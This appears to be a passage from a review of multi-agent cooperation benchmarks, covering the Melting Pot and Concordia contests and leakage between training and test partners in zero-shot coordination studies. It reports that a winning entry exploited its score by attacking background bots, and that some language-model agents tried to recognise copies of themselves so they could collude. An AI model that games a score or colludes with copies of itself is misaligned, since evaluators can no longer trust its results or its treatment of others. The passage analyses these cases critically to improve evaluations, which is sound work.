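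The winner wrote its policies by hand, which the rules allowed. When Agapiou and colleagues introduced Melting Pot 2.0, they argued that "anything goes" in training as long as nobody trains on the test set, because the evaluation is rigorous enough to judge the result. The contest showed that keeping the test set secret is not enough if the score rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Signs of narrow optimisation

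Trivedi and colleagues examined the top 12 teams' games and found that the bots often earned little alongside teams with high focal returns. The problem was worst with hand-written rules. Some of this was unavoidable in Territory, where each wall has only one owner, so an agent that claims more leaves less for the others. The returns alone therefore don't show how much of the bots' loss came from attacks, but the videos show that some of it did.

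The top two teams also did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. In a separate analysis of eight submissions, the winning submission had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because its agents preferred red resources, which another team's description links to defection. The agents had no recognition signal in this game, so they would often have defected against each other, earning as little as 1 each instead of 3. A low-ranked team's submission was the best of the eight in Allelopathic Harvest.

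Chance is unlikely to explain the overall ranking. The teams' 95% confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the ranking held when the organisers used the interquartile mean over games, although the gaps between teams became much smaller. The contest measured focal returns precisely, but they may still be a poor measure of cooperation.

### What the organisers learned

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest:

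- **Hand-written policies exploited the score more than trained ones.** The organisers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't take advantage of the difference between focal agents and bots, and they hadn't considered hand-written policies.
- **The ranking should have used scores for each substrate.** This would have stopped teams from winning by excelling in only a few. The hidden scenarios may also have been more like the public ones than the organisers intended, so they recommend more varied scenarios.
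- **The contest should have used several measures of social welfare.** These would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than focal returns alone.

The organisers deliberately built the hidden scenarios from the same classes as the public ones, changing details such as the number of focal agents or the mixture of bots. This made the contest fairer, because teams could prepare for the kinds of situation they would face. But it also let a team refine its rules on the public bots and expect them to work on the hidden ones. The number of teams above the best baseline stayed at eight, which fits this explanation, though Trivedi and colleagues don't say whether they were the same eight teams each time.

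The wall example shows why one measure of welfare wouldn't be enough. When the focal agents take over the bot's walls without destroying any, the total stays at 30, so a score based on everyone's combined return would not penalise the attack. The attack does show up in the bot's own return, which falls from 10 to 0. The organisers could have added this secondary measure, which Melting Pot already had.

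MeltingTeam, whose entry was among the top six, added the public bots to its training as partners and found no significant improvement. Its implementation also slowed training, so the team left the bots out of the final version. When it tried switching between scenarios from game to game, training became unstable because the rewards varied so much in size. These problems make the experiment weak evidence that training on public bots can't help. Still, the public scenarios seem to have been most useful in the contest for letting people watch their agents fail and then rewrite the agents' rules.

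Other leading teams made their own unfamiliar co-players. Team rookie added a selfish player to its Clean Up training so that its agents would learn to move between the river and the orchard. Team Tess-v1 rewarded its Harvest agents for removing players, by zapping them, who planted any colour but red. In self-play, all the agents soon planted red and unlearned zapping. The team therefore trained eight learning agents alongside eight that acted at random, and later four learning agents alongside twelve random ones. Agents in the 2021 Stag Hunt results had also lost a skill when their own group no longer gave them a reason to use it.

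### A closer look at the entries' abilities

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out whether the best entries were good at cooperation or at something else. They started with 16 labels the organisers had attached to the 51 hidden scenarios. Each label records whether a scenario makes a particular demand, such as reciprocity or forgiveness.

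Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always occurred in the same scenarios, and so did teaching and sanctioning, so Tešić and colleagues removed the duplicate labels. They also kept only demands that went with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: dealing with prosocial newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

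They then fitted a *measurement layout* to each entry. This is a statistical model that estimates a system's abilities from its scores and the demands of each task. The main part of the model is:

λᵢⱼ = (1 − δᵢⱼ) · ρ + δᵢⱼ · θⱼ

Λᵢ = Πⱼ λᵢⱼ

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if test i makes demand j and 0 otherwise. The number θⱼ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and ρ is its *base chance*, which applies wherever a demand is absent. Multiplying the seven values of λᵢⱼ gives Λᵢ, the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the model multiplies these values, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

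Two invented entries show how this works. Entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 for every demand. Entry B has a base chance of 0.90 and abilities of 0.8:

| Demands in the scenario | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95⁷ = **0.70** | 0.90⁷ = **0.48** |
| One | 0.95⁶ × 0.6 = **0.44** | 0.90⁶ × 0.8 = **0.43** |
| Two | 0.95⁵ × 0.6² = **0.28** | 0.90⁵ × 0.8² = **0.38** |

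Entry B is better at everything the labels describe, but A will win a contest in which most scenarios have few of these demands. Tešić and colleagues think something like this may have happened. The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances but were better at only some of the seven abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at convention following, reciprocity or dealing with prosocial newcomers. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or handling time pressure, perhaps because too few scenarios tested these.

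Several trained entries also had high base chances. Tešić and colleagues conclude that these teams, like the winner, may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought no extra reward. If so, banning hand-written policies would not have solved this problem with the contest.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because parts of the result follow from the method. Tešić and colleagues chose the seven demands partly because the higher-scoring submissions did worse where they were present, so it is unsurprising that these submissions did better where the demands were absent. Most demands are also absent from most scenarios, so an entry that scores well overall will tend to get a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success.

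The estimated abilities also depend on focal returns, the same score that the winner exploited. An entry gets credit for dealing with prosocial newcomers if it earns high returns when they are present, even at their expense. The analysis therefore can't identify which entries treated the bots well. It does show that the contest ranking is a poor guide to how entries performed on particular demands. This finding covers only some entries, because Tešić and colleagues left out those whose scores the model predicted badly.

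They recommend labels that overlap less and apply to more scenarios. They also suggest including the substrate in the model, since an entry may seem bad at following conventions only because it is bad at the game where that skill is needed.

### From trained agents to language models

NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* introduces the 2024 competition as a follow-up to the Melting Pot contest, with language models as the players. The competition used Concordia, a software library for text-based social simulations. An agent writes what it will try to say or do, and a language model called the Game Master determines what happens. Another model converts the outcome into a score.

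Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published the results in December 2025. They kept Melting Pot's distinction between a substrate and the players in it. The contest had five substrates:

| Substrate | Situation |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites try to meet at the same pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
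| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher pay and earning their current wage |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt |

The organisers again modelled background strategies on recognisable kinds of people, including naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. They also kept resident and visitor modes. In resident mode, they used a cooperative minority to test whether the agents' cooperation was stable, and an uncooperative one to test whether the agents could resist exploitation.

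Contestants wrote code around a language model rather than training one. The code could store memories, do calculations and construct the model's prompts. Every entry used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could call it only a limited number of times per step, so teams couldn't get a stronger agent by spending more money.

During development, teams could submit one agent every 24 hours and see how it scored in public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 hidden scenarios on the same five substrates, with new settings, different numbers of players and unfamiliar background players, some of them uncooperative. The five best entries then played a final with each other and with a baseline called the rational agent. No team could know in advance who its co-players in the final would be.

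### How well the language-model agents did

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Unlike Melting Pot's, these end points don't depend on which other agents took part. However, a score of 1 may be out of reach with a stubborn co-player, so 0.426 doesn't mean agents got 43% of what they could have achieved.

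The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 15 entries did better than the highest baseline. Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better than the rational agent. The other ten also ranked above it, but their leads were too small to rule out chance.

Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each demand lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues had labelled the demands before the contest, so the results couldn't influence the labels. But they labelled whole substrates, and only Reality Show was labelled as requiring convention following, so a low score there could reflect trouble with conventions or with something else about the game.

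Gemma 2 itself caused some of the failures. Agents lost track of their goals, and contestants found that what an agent said often didn't match what it did. The model was small even in 2024 and is far behind the leading models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current agents would cooperate.

The final produced a very different ranking from the hidden scenarios. The contest used *Elo ratings*, the system known from chess, which estimate how likely one player is to do better than another:

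| Entry | Rating in the hidden scenarios | Rank of 26 | Rating in the final | Rank of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |

The entry that led in the hidden scenarios came last in the final, behind the baseline. The rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.14 for these six agents.

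The original leads were small, though. A lead of d rating points gives a player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the 26 points between first and fifth place in the hidden scenarios give an expected score of only 54%, and noise alone could easily reorder the top five. The baseline's result is more surprising, because in2ai_megamind had led it by 111 points, for an expected score of 65%, but finished 26 points behind it in the final. Three other ways of counting the final's results put in2ai_megamind fourth, ahead of the baseline, so its last place is uncertain. The top three are the same under all of these methods, with taehun_cgcal first.

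That agent's designer had it look for common ground with the other players while still considering its own expected profit. In2ai_megamind instead chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. This approach may have worked better with the organisers' background players than with other strong entries, but a single final is too little evidence to establish that.

### Did the second contest fix the first one's faults?

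The Concordia contest made it harder to win by specialising. Each team had to submit a single agent for all scenarios, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page for 2024, whereas Melting Pot's teams had submitted a separate population for each substrate. The contest's Elo ratings also count wins and losses, so a huge margin in one game can't make up for several defeats. An agent could still recognise a game from its description and switch strategy, but its designers had to prepare for new settings and characters.

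The hidden scenarios also seem to have exposed more overfitting. Several contestants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. Teams had the chance to do this because they compared versions on the public leaderboard for about two months and adjusted their strategies to match the leaders'. But the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, which may explain part of the drop. The test also covered fewer situations, with 14 hidden scenarios compared with 51 in 2023.

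The organisers largely ignored their own advice to use several measures of social welfare. They ranked each agent by its own returns and relied on the scenarios to make cooperation the best way to earn them. Smith and colleagues recalculated the ranking with several voting methods, but these all combine the same scores, which leave out how the co-players fared. Some contestants complained that the Elo ratings didn't always match their idea of cooperation.

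Smith and colleagues also had a language model rate the agents' fairness, empathy and aggressiveness from records of their behaviour. Agents with better ratings tended to earn higher returns, which is encouraging, but the ratings didn't affect the contest result. A language model may also overestimate how well an agent treated the others if the agent's messages were polite.

Some teams again tried to recognise their own side. An agent called Sherlock looked for other Sherlocks to collude with and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself so that they could cooperate. In the hidden scenarios, Secret AIgent ranked 20th and Sherlock 23rd out of 26, both below the rational agent. It isn't clear whether they did poorly because the new contest gave them less to gain from recognition or because Gemma 2 was too weak to make the plan work.

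## How test partners can come to resemble training partners

Both suites require test partners to be kept out of training, but these partners can still resemble the ones used in training. In the 2023 contest, for example, the hidden bots were new to every team, although the teams had already practised on public bots of the same kinds.

*Copying* means that the same bot appears in both training and testing. *Resemblance* means that the bots are different but were made the same way, such as by running the same learning algorithm with a new random seed. Copying always invalidates a test with held-out partners, but the harm from resemblance depends on what the score is for. A firm whose robots will only meet each other should test them with robots built the same way. The score from that test will probably be too high as a prediction of how well the robots would do with people or another firm's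 robots.

Familiar test partners can change a ranking if they help some methods more than others. A method can move up because the partners are familiar to it alone, even if it is no better with unfamiliar partners, but the order stays the same if the partners make the test easier for every method by about the same amount.

### The same recipe with a new seed

The easiest way to get a new partner is to repeat a training run with another random seed. Wang and colleagues found that this can add very little variety. They plotted how often members of several MEP populations triggered each kind of event in two kitchens. The populations behaved alike despite having different seeds, training settings and network designs. This happened even though MEP rewards its members for varied actions.

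So this kind of resemblance is real, at least in event counts, but agents with similar counts can still collide. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, researchers trained ten agents with each of several methods and measured how agents from different runs got on. Their own method, state blocking, trains partners with a penalty for approaching chosen situations, which makes them find other ways to do the task. These are the average returns in Coordination Ring:

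| Method | With itself | With other runs of the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 287 | 41 |
| FCP | 159 | 166 |
| MEP | 142 | 143 |
| State blocking | 333 | 316 |

Self-play agents lose 86% of their return when paired with agents from a new seed, but the change makes almost no difference to agents trained with FCP or MEP. Either FCP and MEP agents can adapt to any partner, or every run of each method produces agents with compatible habits.

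Pairing agents with partners from other methods can help separate the two explanations. In these pairings, most of the older methods did substantially worse than with other runs of the same method, so some of their apparent skill with strangers was probably familiarity with similarly trained partners. The drop may exaggerate this, because a rigid self-play agent lowers almost any partner's return. Using BR-Prox instead of raw returns would partly correct for that.

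### Cross-play within and across algorithms

Researchers call it *cross-play* when they pair agents from separate training runs. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, pointed out that most earlier work had used only one form of it, and gave the different forms separate names:

| Measure | Agent under test | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Any agent from algorithm A | A copy of the same agent |
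| Intra-algorithm cross-play | An agent from one run of A | An agent from another run of A |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play | An agent from A | An agent from any other algorithm in the pool |
| One-sided cross-play | An agent from an algorithm designed for unfamiliar partners | An agent from an algorithm not designed for them |

The distinction matters in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Off-Belief Learning, an algorithm designed to make every training run arrive at the same policy, scored 23.8 out of 25 in cross-play between its own runs. Lucas and Allen found that its agents could do badly with partners trained by other algorithms, which don't necessarily arrive at that policy.

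Cross-play within one algorithm is still the right test for the problem Hu and colleagues set, in which both designers prepare for strangers and could agree on a method in advance. But it is a poor test for an agent that will play with people. In earlier Hanabi experiments that Lucas and Allen cite, people strongly disliked playing with an agent that had excelled in cross-play.

Mixing algorithms creates a different problem, because the result depends on which ones are in the pool. Lucas and Allen warn that scores from different pools therefore can't be compared. A pool of mostly algorithms designed to play with strangers may also favour other algorithms of that type. Lucas and Allen proposed the one-sided measure to reduce this bias.

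These definitions compare the tested agent's algorithm with its partner's but leave out the partners the agent trained with, which matter more for leakage. For example, pairing an FCP agent with a self-play agent counts as cross-play across algorithms because FCP and self-play are different algorithms. But FCP trains its agents with a population of self-play agents, so the test partner resembles the agent's training partners.

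Even the one-sided measure can miss a resemblance between test partners and training partners. Lucas and Allen built their Any-Play agent on the SAD algorithm and trained it to accommodate a partner that learns many styles of play. Plain SAD is also one of the three algorithms that supply the test partners, so the SAD test partners might play in styles similar to those the Any-Play agent practised with.

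Training and test partners overlap more clearly in the pairings across methods in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. The FCP agents trained with 30 partners, taken from three stages of ten self-play runs. Their test partners included agents from ten self-play runs of the same length, produced with the same recipe. If the researchers also reused the runs, the FCP training partners from the final stage would be identical to the self-play test partners.

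The reported average leaves out games between agents of the same method, but this doesn't remove the overlap between test and training partners. Suppose an FCP agent earns 150 with its own training partners and 100 with anyone else. If copies of its training partners make up one of the five groups it meets, its average is (150 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 110 instead of 100.

### Does HSP benefit from a familiar reward family?

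HSP's training partners share ZSC-Eval's basic recipe, but Wang and colleagues changed parts of it for their test partners:

| | HSP's training partners | ZSC-Eval's test partners |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Weights on any number of events, possibly with none on the game's reward | At most three non-zero weights, with the game's reward always included |
| Selection | By the partners' own behaviour | By the behaviour of their best responses |
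| Other partners in the pool | MEP agents | Weaker copies of the selected partners |

HSP selects its partners greedily, starting with a random candidate and repeatedly adding whichever one makes the set's event counts most diverse. Wang and colleagues' version keeps half of the candidates.

These differences don't guarantee that the pools contain different behaviour. A cook who avoids onions and likes fetching dishes could appear in both. Even partners with different reward weights can behave alike. Yu and colleagues found that many of HSP's candidate policies were similar, because a single policy is often optimal under several rewards.

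The shared recipe is therefore established, but it's unclear whether it affected HSP's ranking. HSP came first in 13 of the kitchen rankings (48%) and MEP in eight (30%), with average ranks of 2.0 and 2.4. This lead could be luck. If HSP and MEP had been equally likely to win each of the 21 rankings that went to one of them, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time. This calculation also treats the rankings as independent, although each kitchen has three rankings that use the same test partners.

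Other evidence suggests that HSP has real merit. It also ranked first with people in Counter Circuit, though only third in Coordination Ring. Yu and colleagues tested it with scripted partners after checking that these differed enough from its training pool, and its advantage over rival methods was even larger than with human proxies. But the scripted partners still had strong biases, like the partners HSP prepares for, so the test changed how partners were made more than it changed the assumption about how unfamiliar partners behave.

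In football, HSP did no better than TrajeDi, which doesn't train with preference-driven partners. If familiarity helped a lot, HSP would probably have been ahead there too. HSP seems to be a good method, though its lead in the kitchens may be slightly inflated.

Researchers could measure the effect by dividing the list of events. One HSP agent would train only with partners that like or dislike handling onions, then be tested with partners whose preferences concern only dishes and deliveries. A second would train with partners whose preferences cover the full list, then be tested with the same partners as the first. If the full list helped HSP much more than another kind of added variety helped MEP, familiarity would be the likely reason.

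### The same learning algorithm

Agents with different rewards can still share a learning algorithm. The algorithm influences how random an agent's actions remain, how long it explores, and which of several equally good plans it finds. Suppose agents trained with one algorithm often take random steps, and so get out of each other's way in a corridor. An agent that practises with them may learn to rely on those steps, and get stuck in the corridor when a partner never takes them.

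In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues trained both the ego agents and the test partners with PPO. This overlap probably affects all seven methods in much the same way, so it is more likely to raise every score than to change the ranking.

Resemblance between test and training partners could change the ranking in Melting Pot, where the baselines use different algorithms. If ACB, the best baseline in 2022, was also used to train some of the bots, the ACB agents would have practised with co-players that learned in the same way as those bots. This might have given them an advantage, but Agapiou and colleagues explain ACB's rise without one, by the addition of PopArt. Special rewards and scripts also make Melting Pot's bots behave differently from ordinary agents.

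To test for such an advantage, researchers could train two versions of each bot with different algorithms but keep the reward and script the same. Both kinds of agent would then play with both versions:

| Invented scores | Bots trained with ACB | Bots trained with V-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| ACB agents | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| V-MPO agents | 0.68 | 0.70 |

In this example, only the ACB agents do better with the ACB bots. If ACB just produced easier bots, both kinds of agent would do better with them. The ACB agents lead by 0.12 with the ACB bots and have no lead with the others, so their advantage comes entirely from the shared algorithm. The experiment would take a lot of computing time but little design work, because every bot already has a specification.

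### Published partners

Melting Pot is public, and ZSC-Eval's code lets anyone rebuild partners of the same kind. Only the rule against training on the test set keeps the test partners out of training. Neither suite has a way to tell from a finished agent whether its designers followed the rule.

A careful team would not train on the test partners, but it might still use them to choose its settings. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* provides an example with cross-play, which pairs agents with partners from other runs. The researchers tested different penalty sizes and limits on the number of blocked situations, then chose both separately for each kitchen. In Counter Circuit, they compared the options by cross-play returns, which are also one of the paper's main results.

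Such a choice favours lucky results. Suppose five settings are equally good, but their measured returns vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest-scoring one will look about 12 points better than it is. Luck probably doesn't explain all of state blocking's lead in Counter Circuit, where it earned 168 with other runs of its own method and FCP earned 107. A smaller lead could disappear if the researchers repeated the test with fresh partners.

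Hidden partners prevent this kind of tuning only if teams get no feedback from them, and teams in the 2023 contest did get feedback. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from repeating the test, watching the failures or finding faulty bots. Melting Pot's failed exploiters and the random agent that beat trained cooks would be hard to interpret without access to the scenarios.

As a compromise, the organisers could publish the recipe but keep the seeds and chosen preferences secret until the results are in, then release the partners. ZSC-Eval suits this approach because making new partners mostly takes computing time, whereas new Melting Pot bots also need a designer. They would have to retest older agents with each new pool, since scores from different pools aren't comparable.

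Keeping the test partners secret prevents copying, but training partners can still resemble them if the method for generating them is public and allows few variations. ZSC-Eval's football drill has only 38 possible sets of preference weights, all of them published. A team could train a partner for each set and prepare for every preference in the test without seeing any test partners. The secret seeds would change only the habits that the preferences don't determine.

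### How studies in 2026 built their pools

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced an agent that sorts its training partners into groups and trains a specialist for each group. During a game, it guesses which group its partner belongs to and uses the matching specialist. Their pool and those in two other 2026 studies compare as follows:

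| Study and game | Test partners | The new agent's training partners | Same family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Burrito | 12 of 24 preference-driven candidates | Generated from the play of 24 MEP agents | No |
| Yang and colleagues, *Overcooked* | 12 of 60 preference-driven candidates | Generated from the play of 24 MEP agents | No |
| Yang and colleagues, Melting Pot's mining game | Three official bots | Generated from the play of 24 MEP agents | No |
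| Ni and colleagues, *Overcooked* | Ten agents with random event rewards | Ten other agents with random event rewards | Yes |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, *Overcooked* | Agents from five other methods | Copies of itself and partners that avoid chosen situations | Partly |

Yang and colleagues separated the families most clearly. For Burrito, another cooking game, they listed nine behaviours, such as chopping ingredients and washing plates, in three groups of three. Each candidate likes or dislikes each of the three behaviours in one group, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates per group and 24 in all. For *Overcooked*, they drew 60 candidates from ZSC-Eval's own reward list, with tomatoes added. In both games, they chose the final 12 by best-response diversity.

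None of the rival methods trained with preference-driven partners either, so none had HSP's potential advantage. Leaving HSP out makes the comparison cleaner, but then the study can't show how much that advantage would help. The separation in the mining game is just as clear, but three bots cover very few kinds of co-player.

Ni and colleagues trained both pools of partners with a cooperative learning algorithm called VDN. Each agent received random bonuses or penalties for six kinds of event, such as picking up a plate. They argue that the test partners follow different strategies because their rewards differ. But both pools' rewards come from the same random distribution, so the test measures whether an agent can handle new partners of a kind it trained with.

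They report the result as cross-play across algorithms. This fits the definition because VDN didn't train the agent under test, but VDN did train all of that agent's practice partners. The main baseline, a single agent trained to work with everyone, used the same practice partners, so the new agent had no advantage from familiarity. The test may still favor the new agent's design, because an agent that assigns every unfamiliar partner to a known group will do well if most of those partners belong to one. Testing with partners trained by a different method would show how well it does when they don't.

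Ni and colleagues also provide a way to check how close two pools are. To form their groups, they measured the similarity of two pairs of agents, A and B, by swapping partners:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

Here A₁ and A₂ trained together, as did B₁ and B₂. If the original pairs earn 200 and 160, and the mixed pairs earn 150 and 120, the similarity is 270/360 = 0.75. Ni and colleagues calculated this similarity within the training pool, where the ten pairs in one kitchen fell into three groups. Calculating it between the training and test pools would show whether each test partner already had a close match in training. With ten pairs in each pool, this would take only 200 mixed pairings.

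A similarity near 1 means the two pairs' habits are compatible, which can also happen when the kitchen is easy. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* earned 500 with themselves and 499 with agents from other runs. Researchers should therefore compare the similarity with that between pools from clearly different training recipes in the same kitchen.

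### What to disclose about a test pool

Yang and colleagues state that no test partner, earlier checkpoint of one, or reward weight reached any stage of the tested agent's training. Other studies could include a similar statement. It rules out copying and the direct use of test rewards, but leaves some doubt about tuning, because they describe their systematic search for some settings without naming the partners they used to compare the options.

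A fuller disclosure would cover these points:

- How the researchers made the training and test partners, including the algorithms, rewards, seeds and selection rules, and how many candidates they started with.
- Which test partners share a recipe with the training partners of each method in the comparison. Readers need this for the rival methods as well as the new one, since a partner that is new to one may be familiar to another.
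- Whether any training run supplied partners for both pools, even at different stages of training.
- Which partners the researchers used to choose settings, checkpoints and the final version of the agent.
- How similar the two pools are in practice, measured by swapping partners or by another method that reflects returns.
- Where other researchers can get the test partners, or when the partners will become available if they are still secret.

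Evaluations should also report a separate score for each family of test partner. An average over preference-driven cooks, scripted cooks and self-play agents could hide that a method does well only with the family it trained on. Separate scores let a reader who expects to deploy an agent with unfamiliar partners give most weight to the test partners least like those in training.
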